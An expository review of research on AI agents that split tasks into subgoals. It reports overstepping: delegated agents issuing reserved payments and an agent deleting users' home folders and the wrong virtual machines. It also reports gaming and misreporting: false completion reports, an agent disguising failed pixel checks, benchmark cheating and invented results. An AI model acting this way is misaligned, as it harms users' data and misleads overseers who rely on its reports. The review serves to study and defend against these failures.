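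The number of tool calls explains part of that rise. Reserved actions made up about 0.07% of a single agent's tool calls, 0.1% of the peers', 0.5% with one level of supervision, and 1.1% with either two or three. Hierarchies with three levels made twice as many calls as those with two, but each call was about as likely to be a reserved action. Volume alone doesn't explain the earlier increases, because the share of calls that were reserved actions also rose.

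Xu and colleagues acknowledge that depth, handoffs and tool calls all increased together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth. They rule out the number of agents as the cause because eight peers did no worse than two. But eight peers made no more tool calls than two peers did and could hand the task over only six times, so some of them may have done nothing.

The hierarchies may not have divided the work. A typical task had about four required steps, yet a three-level hierarchy made 69 tool calls. In a task about a doctor's consultation note, three workers each sent, published and filed the same note, so each seems to have been given the whole job instead of a part of it.

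These subtasks also lacked the kind of checks that might make an agent optimize too narrowly. Each brief had a section called a "completion contract", but the workers had no tests to run and no score to raise. The user's written request stated the condition, so the agents didn't have to infer it. The experiment is therefore evidence about handing a task down through several agents, and it doesn't show whether checkable subgoals would have increased or reduced the overstepping.

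### Two ways to enforce a condition

Xu and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a separate model reads the user's original request and writes a rule for each tool that allows its use, requires approval first, or forbids it. The system then checks every tool call against these rules, regardless of what the handoffs contained. In the vendor task, an agent could draft the batch of payments immediately but would need the user's approval to issue them.

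The second defence passes the rules along with the task. At each handoff, a model can make the rules stricter but never looser. This model sees the subtask and the receiving agent's role, but not the user's request.

Each cell gives the share of tasks with a reserved action, then the share with all the required work done, averaged over the peer groups and hierarchies:

| Model | No defence | Rules from the original request | Rules passed down |
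|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5%, 94.0% | 5.1%, 94.7% | 0.0%, 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6%, 94.9% | 3.1%, 93.0% | 0.0%, 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2%, 90.1% | 2.0%, 91.2% | 0.0%, 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2%, 84.5% | 5.2%, 80.4% | 0.2%, 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6%, 94.7% | 0.4%, 93.5% | 0.0%, 86.7% |
| Sol directing Nano | 12.5%, 94.2% | 2.0%, 89.7% | 0.0%, 57.9% |

Passing the rules down almost eliminated reserved actions, but it also blocked 54.5% of the required calls that Qwen attempted. An agent that narrows the rules has to predict which tools the agents below it will need, and if it wrongly excludes one, no agent further down can restore it. This defence also increased token use by 16% to 42%, compared with 7% to 19% for the other defence.

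Going back to the original request had a much smaller downside, and it worked better than the table suggests. No real user took part, so the test software approved every request for confirmation, including requests to take reserved actions. In a recalculation that assumed the user refused every request, reserved actions fell to 0.1% of tasks or less. Refusing everything also blocked some legitimate work, which reduced completion by 5.8 percentage points for Sol's team and by at most 1.1 for every other team. A real user who approved only the right requests should do better than one who approved or refused them all.

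This defence needs a written condition that applies to a particular tool. It could stop an agent from paying a vendor too early, but it would help much less with a vague condition, such as keeping a program easy to maintain.

### The deleted home folders

In July 2026, several people reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files while working in Codex. Xu and colleagues begin their paper with one of these cases as an example of how delegation can go wrong. The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home folder during a cleanup task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), a subagent reportedly got the folder's location wrong and ran the command that deleted it.

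Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex at OpenAI, said the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access and were running it without its usual protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to change $HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to create a temporary folder. It then deleted the home folder by mistake. The quoted passage doesn't mention subagents, and a single agent could make the same mistake.

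*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes the report that most resembles a failed handoff. The developer Joey Kudish said that Codex finished its task correctly, then began a cleanup nobody had asked for and passed a wrong or incomplete location to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home folder. If his account is right, Codex passed the error on in the handoff, but it had already decided to clean up, and an agent working alone with the wrong location would have deleted the same files.

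Sol also overstepped without any sign of a faulty handoff. In an internal case Ticong cites from OpenAI's safety report on the model, a user approved the deletion of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted three others. OpenAI found that the model tended to assume it could do anything the user hadn't explicitly forbidden. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, instructions to be especially persistent made its destructive behaviour worse. This adds to the suspicion about the "end-to-end" instructions in the office experiment.

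Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since changed Codex so that deletion commands verify their targets before running. Like the rules taken from the user's original request, this protection doesn't depend on one agent passing information to another.

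## Unfinished work reported as done, and cheating on checks

The user in the immunization case learned what the agents had done from a closing report, and the report was wrong. Agents that work alone also write such reports, and people often accept the work after reading only the report. If an agent takes a passed check as proof that the whole job is done, its report won't mention problems the check didn't cover.

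### Claims that go beyond the record

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They collected 435 work reports from 500 randomly chosen sessions, at most one per session, and compared each report with the record of what the agent had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went further than the record supported.

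Some of those claims may have been true but unproven, and others were minor errors, such as a wrong file count. The developers were also early adopters who had agreed to session logging, so the figure may not hold for other users.

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues used a second collection of 339 claims. In each case a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated how well the task had gone, in three main ways (two claims fit more than one):

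| What the agent did | Share of the claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Called work complete when a required part was missing | 32.4% | An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong repository. |
| Promised behaviour that failed under some condition | 20.9% | An agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000, but the search page still asked for 100. |
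| Treated an intermediate result as proof of something further | 16.5% | A plug-in started in 19 milliseconds in a test that used a stand-in for the real program. The agent said it should start normally, and it hung when the user tried it. |

The third row is the clearest case of treating a passed check as a finished job, and it is much smaller than the 69% total. The collection probably also overstates that total, because users are more likely to notice a broken program than an agent's wrong explanation of a bug.

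These developers were doing ordinary work and weren't scoring the agents. The study also doesn't compare divided tasks with undivided ones, so it can't show that subgoals led to the false claims. Yang and colleagues mention a suggestion that training rewards agents more for finishing than for reporting accurately, but they don't test it.

Sorting out a false claim took a median of three further messages from the user and nearly six minutes of the agent's time. A second model could have caught many of these claims earlier. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of those they had marked. A version that was also given the common patterns found 87%.

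### Checks that agents write for themselves

An agent can also make this mistake with tests it devises itself. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the model Kimi K3's failures on 63 hard command-line tasks. The agent couldn't see the tests that would decide its score, so it had to devise its own. It failed 45 tasks. Ten of those runs ended without a final report, and in the other 35 the agent reported that it had verified every requirement.

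In one task, the agent had to design a simple game console whose video output matched a reference image pixel by pixel. It built its own model of the console for comparison and fixed the faults that caused most of the differences. It then hid the remaining differences by comparing frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the design, and reported a perfect match although 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong. When the same AI model ran in different software, it solved the task by fixing the remaining fault instead of changing the comparison.

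In three of the 35 cases, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its own work, such as a fault in its test, and then failed the official tests on that point. In the other 32, the review found no sign that the agent had noticed a problem.

A review of only the failed runs can't show how often a report of finished work is true. If all 18 successful runs also ended with that report, 35 of the 53 reports were false. A stronger model would probably do better, since GPT-6 Astra solved 38 of the 63 tasks in the software that suited it best.

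Li and colleagues had switched off the software's planning and subagent features, so a formal division into subgoals can't explain these reports. No one had given the agent an incomplete test to aim for, either. The software prompted it to recheck every requirement before finishing, but in the console task it kept using the same faulty comparison for seven more turns.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, describes a similar failure by Claude Opus 4.7. The agent was extending a program that runs WebAssembly, a code format for web browsers. Its own test run showed 34,212 passes and no failures. But the official tests also included invalid programs that the software should reject, and the agent's tests had silently accepted them. Claude's C compiler had the same weakness, although its tests came from other people.

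### Steps that belong to no subtask

Some of the work in a task falls outside its subtasks. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 repetitive office jobs, such as turning a pile of receipts into an expense report. It divides each job into preparation, one subtask for each receipt or other item, and closing actions, which for an expense report might be filling in the summary and submitting the form. An agent that entered every receipt correctly and then stopped would have finished every subtask without filing the report.

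Agents often stopped even earlier, before they had processed all the items. Wu and colleagues therefore added an orchestrator, which gave a fresh agent one item at a time. They also tried showing the agents how a person had handled a few of the items. These are the shares of subtasks that an agent based on GPT-5 completed correctly:

| | One agent for the whole job | Orchestrator with a new agent for each item |
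|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| Human demonstration | 41.2% | 27.4% |

This directly compares dividing a job with leaving it whole, and dividing did worse in both rows. The numbers aren't exact, as the paper elsewhere gives 23.4% for the first cell, but the losses from dividing are much larger than the difference between the two figures.

The orchestrator helped agents keep going to the last item, but the harm came from errors that one agent left for the next. In one job, the fifth agent wrongly removed receipts that earlier agents had uploaded, couldn't find the files again and gave up. The sixth had no way to tell what the fifth had done. It found a form with every number already filled in, concluded that it only had to upload a receipt, and reported success.

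So this is mostly another case of lost information, like the failed handoffs among subagents. The table also counts only the subtasks, so it can't show whether splitting the job made agents more likely to skip the final actions. If they do skip them, the obvious remedy is to make "submit the form" a subtask too, though someone has to think of including it.

Other requirements are harder to list in advance. One attempt at a Slack-like chat program in *SWE-Marathon* passed the automated checks on its servers and messaging, but a second agent that opened the program in a browser couldn't get past the sign-up window.

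### Splitting up very large projects

Engineers who have run agents for days say dividing the work fixes some of these problems. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of a November 2025 post by Anthropic's engineers, lists what went wrong when agents worked on a large project over several sessions. Some tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with the code half written. Agents in later sessions had no memory of the earlier ones, saw that a lot of code already existed, and declared the project finished.

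Anthropic's engineers responded by having one agent turn the product description into a task list and another build one feature at a time. The first agent saves the features in a file, so a new session can look up what is still missing instead of guessing from the amount of code (AI Engineer, 2026). In this case, agents stopped too early because their goal was undivided, and subgoals gave them a reason to continue.

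A feature marked complete on the list may still not work. According to the same summary, agents often marked features complete without testing them end to end. The summary gives no figures for either problem, so readers can't tell whether the list prevented more false reports of completion than it allowed.

Agents may also stop early for reasons unrelated to how the work is divided. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit. The engineers dealt with this by periodically clearing the context.

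Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran into a different problem when it put hundreds of agents on one project. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents were equals at first and chose their own tasks through a shared file. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for making the whole program work. Lin doesn't mention any score or reward that could explain this.

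Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners study the code and create tasks, while workers complete those tasks without considering the larger goal. After each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems, though the agents still needed regular fresh starts to keep them from drifting or focusing too narrowly.

Both arrangements split the work into tasks, so splitting alone can't explain why the first group neglected the hard parts. The second arrangement made some agents responsible for the whole project, which may explain the improvement. But Cursor changed several things between the two and published no measurements.

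In January 2026, Cursor used the second arrangement to build a web browser. The agents made impressive progress, writing over a million lines of code in about a week. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, was honest that the browser was unfinished, saying that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

### The port of Bun to Rust

A project with many checked subgoals can also succeed. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, and Claude Code depends on it. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

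Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, each with its own goal. Early ones wrote a translation guide and applied it to 1,448 files. Later ones fixed Rust compiler errors, got individual commands working, and got the whole program to pass its tests. Two other copies of Claude reviewed every line during the translation stage, but Sumner writes that none of the code worked when that stage ended. The agents had met the subgoal for every file, but nobody could mistake this for the end of the job, because the next workflows had to compile and run the program.

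The existing tests covered Bun's purpose unusually well, with about a million assertions, or individual checks, on what it should do. Because the team had written them in TypeScript rather than Zig, the same tests could check the new version. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor. Most projects have no comparable tests. The agents could also consult the old program for behavior the tests didn't cover, whereas an agent building something new has only the request.

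Even so, the tests missed much of what the port was meant to fix. Sumner wanted to get rid of crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in handling memory, which persisted in the old version even though the team ran its tests with a memory checker after every change. Rust's compiler added another check, because it automatically rejects many such mistakes. It can't guarantee the memory safety of code marked "unsafe", which Sumner planned to reduce later.

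The reviewing agents saw the proposed change but none of the reasoning behind it, and they had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled without errors but would have freed memory while another library was still using it.

Sumner also watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong, so the project doesn't show how agents behave when left alone with a checklist. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an early version of one of its models, so he has a stake in the result he describes.

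The outcome is public, though. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Sumner says that it starts 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found a version of Bun that hadn't been officially released in a copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that it uses the Rust version. A translation is mostly meant to go unnoticed, but a few weeks without obvious problems are weaker evidence that the code has no rare memory faults or will be easy to maintain.

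Sumner never tried giving Claude the whole job in one instruction, so we can't tell from the port how much dividing the work helped. But the port does show that an agent can work through dozens of checked subgoals and still serve the overall purpose, at least when several different checks cover that purpose and a person is watching.

### Cheating on long tasks

The agents described so far did real work and overestimated it, but others try to pass a check without doing the work. Desai and colleagues looked for this in *SWE-Marathon*. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each of the 20 tasks, and used a language model to help examine the records of all 1,300 runs. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, and in 10.2% it submitted work designed to get around the tests. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these submissions,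 so none received any credit. The true rates may be higher, since some cheating leaves no trace.

The rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 0.5%, and MiniMax M2.7 never did. The tasks alone can't explain why some models cheated so much more often, because all of them faced the same tasks and tests.

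The software around the model mattered too. In a closer study of failures on ten of the tasks, cheating accounted for 24% of GPT-5.5's failures in OpenAI's Codex and 57% in a simpler open-source program. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, had no failures from cheating, but 20% of its failures came from relying on its own inadequate tests, the largest such share. These percentages are based on small numbers, but they suggest that a model that doesn't cheat on checks can still rely on inadequate ones.

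Some agents seem to cheat because they have given up on the real task. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded after about 25 steps that it couldn't do the job honestly, then began planning a way around the tests. Attempts to cheat also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task.

These results are evidence of what some models do when they know their work will be tested and doing the task honestly seems to take too long. They aren't evidence about dividing a goal, because the agents received each task whole, divided it however they liked, and cheated on the tests that would decide the final score.

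### More steps, or a check the agent can't run

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, comes closer to separating the two explanations by varying the number of steps in a task. The benchmark chains together up to seven steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. For example, an agent might find the period when a computer system behaved abnormally, extract the records from that period, and match them to other data. Thaman tested 13 models, none newer than 2025.

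Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, then jumped at five and levelled off. The extra chance to cheat at each added step doesn't by itself explain the jump, because it would make the rate rise smoothly. With a 1% chance at each step, for instance, the rate would be 3.9% for four steps (1 − 0.99⁴), 4.9% for five and 6.8% for seven.

Thaman's explanation is that agents can check the first four steps themselves, but the grader judges the fifth on data they can't see. On this view, agents cheat more when they can't tell whether their honest work is good enough, and the number of subgoals matters less. That would be a reason to give agents checks they can run.

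But the evidence for the jump is weak. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at five steps represents about five chains out of 65. The fifth step may also be harder than the earlier ones. When Thaman made the steps harder without adding new ways to cheat, all 13 models cheated more. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard versions cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases, though increases that small could be chance.

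Dividing a task creates more places to cheat, but if difficulty causes the cheating, smaller pieces may also be easy enough to do honestly. Thaman didn't give any model the same work as a single undivided task, so the benchmark can't show which effect is larger.

Training probably matters more than either. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero start from the same base model, but R1-Zero was then trained mainly through reinforcement learning, and V3 more by imitating examples. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

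Where their reasoning was visible, the models explicitly justified 72% of their cheating, usually by saying it was the practical thing to do. R1-Zero, for example, invented plausible results for a machine-learning model it hadn't trained, explaining that time was short and it needed to submit something valid.

Thaman also reran the tasks with stricter checks at each step and less access to files the agents didn't need. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed. The tasks were still divided into the same steps, so dividing them had not made the cheating inevitable, and the stricter checks were part of what reduced it.

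## Ways to keep the purpose in view

Some conditions don't belong to any single step, so stricter checks on each step can't ensure that they are met. Either the agent has to keep the user's larger goal in view while it works, or someone has to compare the finished work with that goal. Researchers have built tools for both, and have also tried training agents to manage without them. Most of these researchers measured whether agents completed more tasks, which is only indirect evidence about the parts of the user's goal that nobody checks.

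### Bringing the plan back

The obvious remedy for an agent that loses sight of the larger goal is to repeat the goal, much as Fishbach, Dhar and Zhang turned people's thoughts back to their commitment. *ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this to agents. The model writes a full list of subtasks but attempts only the first, splitting it further if it is too big for one action. When the model finishes a subtask, the software adds the parent plan to the end of the context again, along with the remaining subtasks and the model's latest reasoning about them. The model then revises the list before continuing. This keeps the plan in the recent context even after the software has deleted older messages to save space.

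They tested this with GPT-4o in a simulated kitchen, where even a perfect cook needs between 10 and 82 actions to complete a recipe. In half of the recipes, some steps take time, so the agent should do something else while it waits. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| How the agent worked | Every step immediate | Some steps take time |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous record, no formal subtasks | 38% | 24% |
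| Subtasks, each with its own separate context | 40% | 14% |
| Subtasks, with the parent plan brought back (*ReCAP*) | 70% | 53% |

Dividing the task helped a lot when the system restored the parent plan after each subtask, but didn't help overall when each subtask had a separate context. Restoring the plan may not explain the whole difference, because the three systems differ in other ways and Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the second one to the kitchen themselves.

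Dividing tasks more finely also helped. On one cheeseburger recipe, *ReCAP* succeeded 80% of the time with no limit on levels of subtasks, 60% with a limit of four levels, 10% with three and 0% with two.

However, much of the improvement came from getting past obstacles. When lettuce was lying on the chopping board, the agent without subtasks repeatedly put an onion on top of it and took it off again, while *ReCAP* moved the lettuce. Clearing obstacles is useful, but it is a different skill from remembering a condition that the recipe leaves out.

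The method made no difference when agents checked factual claims, which usually takes fewer than ten actions. On short household tasks, it raised the success rate from 84% to 91%, but also raised the cost of 134 tasks from about $38 to $118.

Another weakness is that the software repeats the model's own plan. If that plan omits something the user wanted, repeating it more often won't help. In the subscription review, if the plan had no step for edge cases, the copy brought back after each subtask wouldn't have one either.

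### A second model that watches

A supervisor that reads the user's request can detect when the plan itself has gone wrong. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained such a supervisor to correct what they call goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal dominates the overall goal. In one example, an agent searches for a film and identifies the actress it needs to answer a question, but then searches for the same film three more times instead of moving on.

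After each step, the supervisor quickly estimates whether stepping in now would change the outcome. If the estimate is high enough, the supervisor reasons at greater length and writes a correction. To train it, Shen and colleagues took partly finished runs, tried several corrections, and let each run continue to the end. They rewarded corrections that led to better answers than leaving the agent alone.

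They also had the same model help in two more familiar ways. The agent scored 42.7 without help, averaged over seven sets of questions:

| What the second model did | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a plan at the start | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| Reviewed the answer at the end | 41.6 | 44.9 |
| Corrected the agent while it worked | 44.5 | 49.4 |

The trained supervisor intervened about once per question. Its lead can't be due only to the second model having more knowledge than the first, because the same model also did the planning and reviewing.

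Without training, supervision could do harm. In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that stepped in at every handoff lowered the score by 7.1 points and raised the number of turns from about 9 to 24. A trained one raised the score by 5.3 points. So it isn't enough to tell a model to keep the others on track, at least with models this small. (The supervisor had 8 billion parameters and the single agent 7 billion, far fewer than current leading models.)

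The training also rewarded the supervisor only for better answers. If a user cared about something the answer score didn't measure, such as the reliability of the sources, the supervisor would have had no incentive to learn to protect it.

### Checking the whole before stopping

Another approach audits the work only after the agent reports that it has finished. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that operates a desktop computer. A model first turns the user's request into a list of requirements, and a verifier checks them off as the work proceeds. When every item has passed and the agent declares the task done, an auditor looks for reasons to reject that claim.

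The auditor sees the user's exact words, recent screenshots and the evidence for each item, but not the agent's plan or reasoning. It is instructed to trust the user's words if the list conflicts with them. This is a sensible response to the first premise of the argument against subgoals, because it allows for the possibility that the list covers less than the request.

In one task, an agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences. It claimed to be done after eight, the auditor rejected the claim, and the agent went on to find all 21. This one case is most of the evidence for the auditor itself. The complete system raised the success rate of the model Qwen3.5-27B from 31.6% to 62.2% on a benchmark of desktop tasks, but it also changed how the model planned, remembered and recovered from errors.

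The verifier that checks items off the list makes many mistakes. In a test on 354 finished runs, it recognized 81% of the successful ones, compared with 67% for a verifier that saw only screenshots. But judging by the reported scores, more than a quarter of the runs it approved had failed. Wu and colleagues examined 83 failures of the complete system and attributed 30% of them mainly to the verifier.

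Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested how much a gate achieves on its own. Their agents had to complete a set number of items, such as finding 100 files in a code repository that fit a description. The gate blocked any attempt to stop before an outside program had confirmed the full number. A further version also kept track of what the agent had already done and steered it towards what remained. These are the success rates for GPT-4.1 in one of the two agent programs they used:

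| | Finding files | Small data tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 30.6% | 0% |
| Gate | 38.9% | 0% |
| Gate and progress tracking | 72.2% | 29.2% |

The gate's 8-point gain on finding files could easily be chance. On the data tasks, every run with only a gate ran out of steps before finishing. The gate stopped agents from quitting early, but not from inspecting the same item repeatedly or failing to submit their work. Progress tracking helped much more, partly because the software did some of the agent's job by sometimes replacing a useless action with a better one.

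Reminders didn't help stronger agents either. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each succeeded on seven of nine tasks that required 50 files, but on only three of nine that required 100. When Cai and colleagues told the agents to keep a checklist of accepted files and the number still missing, neither completed more tasks than before.

These tasks suit a gate unusually well because reaching the number is the whole goal. In other tasks, a gate can be as incomplete as the checks before it. If the gate for the subscription review required a recommendation on every contract, the review that broke an integration would still pass. Gated training rewards have the same limitation. If a gate returns reasons for its rejections, it also gives the agent a new check to work towards, and the agent may fix only the problems listed, as the coding agents did with the named tests in the library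 experiment.

A verifier can also be so strict that its own subgoal displaces the goal of the task. Shen and colleagues describe one that kept rejecting correct answers because it accepted only answers beyond doubt, which sent the team into repeated rounds of revision.

### Training on long tasks

An agent that kept track of the larger goal on its own would need fewer of these aids. Ritchie and colleagues think that practice on long tasks can teach agents to do this. They first trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B to imitate 3,000 high-scoring runs by another model, then used reinforcement learning on 363 office tasks, with eight attempts at each. The reward for each attempt was the share of the grader's criteria it met. One might expect this kind of reward to make an agent narrower.

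The trained model solved 27.5% of the office tasks set aside for testing, up from 10%. It also solved 26.3% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, up from 20.5%, although the training included no software tasks.

In some cases, the trained model kept to a requirement that the original model applied at first but later broke. One software task required a parser to preserve control characters such as line breaks. The original model wrote correct code, then changed it to pass an outdated test that expected the parser to remove a final line break. The trained model kept the correct code. In another task, every course in a student's schedule had to be at second-year level. The original model identified a statistics course as breaking this rule, but later added it while fixing an overloaded semester and incorrectly reported that the whole schedule complied. The trained model fixed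 the semester another way.

The parser is a particularly good example of an agent satisfying a check at the expense of the purpose, and of training apparently correcting this. But Ritchie and colleagues chose their examples from 103 tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed. Such examples can illustrate an improvement but can't establish how common it was, and they leave out any tasks on which training made the model worse. The researchers had no overall measure of how well either model kept to higher-level goals. Their broader statistics cover other habits, such as running a formal test, which rose from 37.5% to 73.3% of software runs.

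They trained one model once, and they call it a hypothesis that long tasks helped the model keep to its goal. The model may instead have become more persistent or better at following instructions. They didn't compare training on office tasks with an equal amount of software training, or vary the task features they think mattered. Some of the gain may also have come from imitating the other model's runs.

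### Judgement alongside measures

Employers have long dealt with incomplete measures by having a manager judge the work as a whole. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) models this practice. A bonus based on judgement can reward things that no formal measure covers, but a court can't enforce it, so workers have to trust the employer to pay. In the model, formal measures and judgement sometimes work only in combination. But a good enough formal measure can also undermine the judgement-based bonus, because an employer who can fall back on the measure has less to lose by breaking the promise to pay.

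That last problem depends on a worker doubting that the bonus will come, so it has no obvious equivalent in an AI agent. The benefit carries over better. *MONA* tested a version of it, in which an overseer's approval is a subjective evaluation of each step. The auditor in *StructAgent* also judges the work as a whole, though before delivery and not as a reward. But when the judge is a model, an agent in training can learn what the judge overrates, as the model that answered mathematics problems with "Happy Birthday" did.

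Locke and Latham recommend learning goals for complex tasks, but this option is less developed for agents. In the subscription review, a user could ask the agent to find out what each tool is connected to before mentioning any savings target. The agent experiments by Zhang, Shen, Wu, Cai and their colleagues all used goals for results, so they can't show whether learning goals would help.

### Giving the reason with the task

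Armed forces divide work among people who may lose contact with whoever gave the orders, so many use *mission command*, in which an order states the *commander's intent*. This covers the purpose of the mission, the result the commander wants and the limits on how to get there. Subordinates decide on the method. Suppose a unit has orders to hold a bridge so that enemy trucks can't reach a town. If the trucks start crossing at a ford upstream, the soldiers will go on holding the bridge unless they know the reason for the subgoal.

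The method has drawbacks. MINDEF, Singapore's defence ministry, notes that detailed instructions leave subordinates little room for initiative, but that commanding by intent means giving up some control, accepting some risk and relying on deep trust. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* quotes American army doctrine, under which mission command requires competent people who trust each other and share an understanding of the situation.

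Not every agent deserves that trust. An agent as presumptuous as GPT-5.6 Sol might treat the reason for a task as another excuse to overstep. If it knows that the purpose of a batch of payments is to get vendors paid on time, it may conclude that it should send the money. Xu and colleagues therefore insist that delegation can pass on or narrow the user's permission but never widen it, and that preparing an action doesn't authorize an agent to take it. The limits in a commander's intent matter as much as the purpose. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) warns that agents may be more prone to drift when their prompts don't spell out every relevant constraint.

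Tomašev and colleagues include clarity of intent in their definition of good delegation. They worry that agents will carry out any instruction that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so that a small misunderstanding at the top of a delegation chain passes straight to the bottom. They want agents to question a request when its context makes it ambiguous. An agent that knows why it has a task is much better able to do this.

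Common practice is less ambitious. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every brief to a subagent state the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the format of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The list doesn't include the reason for the task. Claude Code also offers a fork, which gives the new agent the first agent's entire context, including the original request. But a fork loses the short context that makes subagents attractive.

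In War on the Rocks, a writer with military training describes using the military method at home, giving dozens of agents a commander's intent and having them look for underpriced AI hardware. The writer is pleased with the arrangement, but we can't tell from one anecdote whether the agents would have done worse with ordinary instructions.

Two experiments come closer to testing this. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that removing the goal-tracking parts of a multi-agent system lowered its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro from 66.7% to 58.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The difference is only four tasks out of 51, though the rate also fell in the other three settings the researchers tried. Removing the agents' ability to ask for help and split tasks lowered it further, to 52.9%, so this system benefited from both dividing the work and keeping track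 of the goal.

The other is a variation on *ReCAP*, in which the software brought back the list of remaining subtasks without the reasoning behind it. Success on the cheeseburger recipe fell from 80% to 55%. If each figure comes from 20 attempts, as seems likely from the round percentages, successes fell from 16 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of telling an agent why its subtask matters. Goal tracking can also show an agent what remains to be done, and the reasoning in *ReCAP* may include practical details as well as purposes. A direct test would give all subagents the same subtask and check but tell only half of them its purpose, much as the student proofreaders were told what the brochure was for. It would then score the subagents on a requirement that the check leaves out.

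Such a test could be hard to score when the right response is to depart from the instructions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers have no standard way to tell whether an agent has sensibly changed its priorities after new intelligence or is pursuing a mistaken idea of what its commander wanted.
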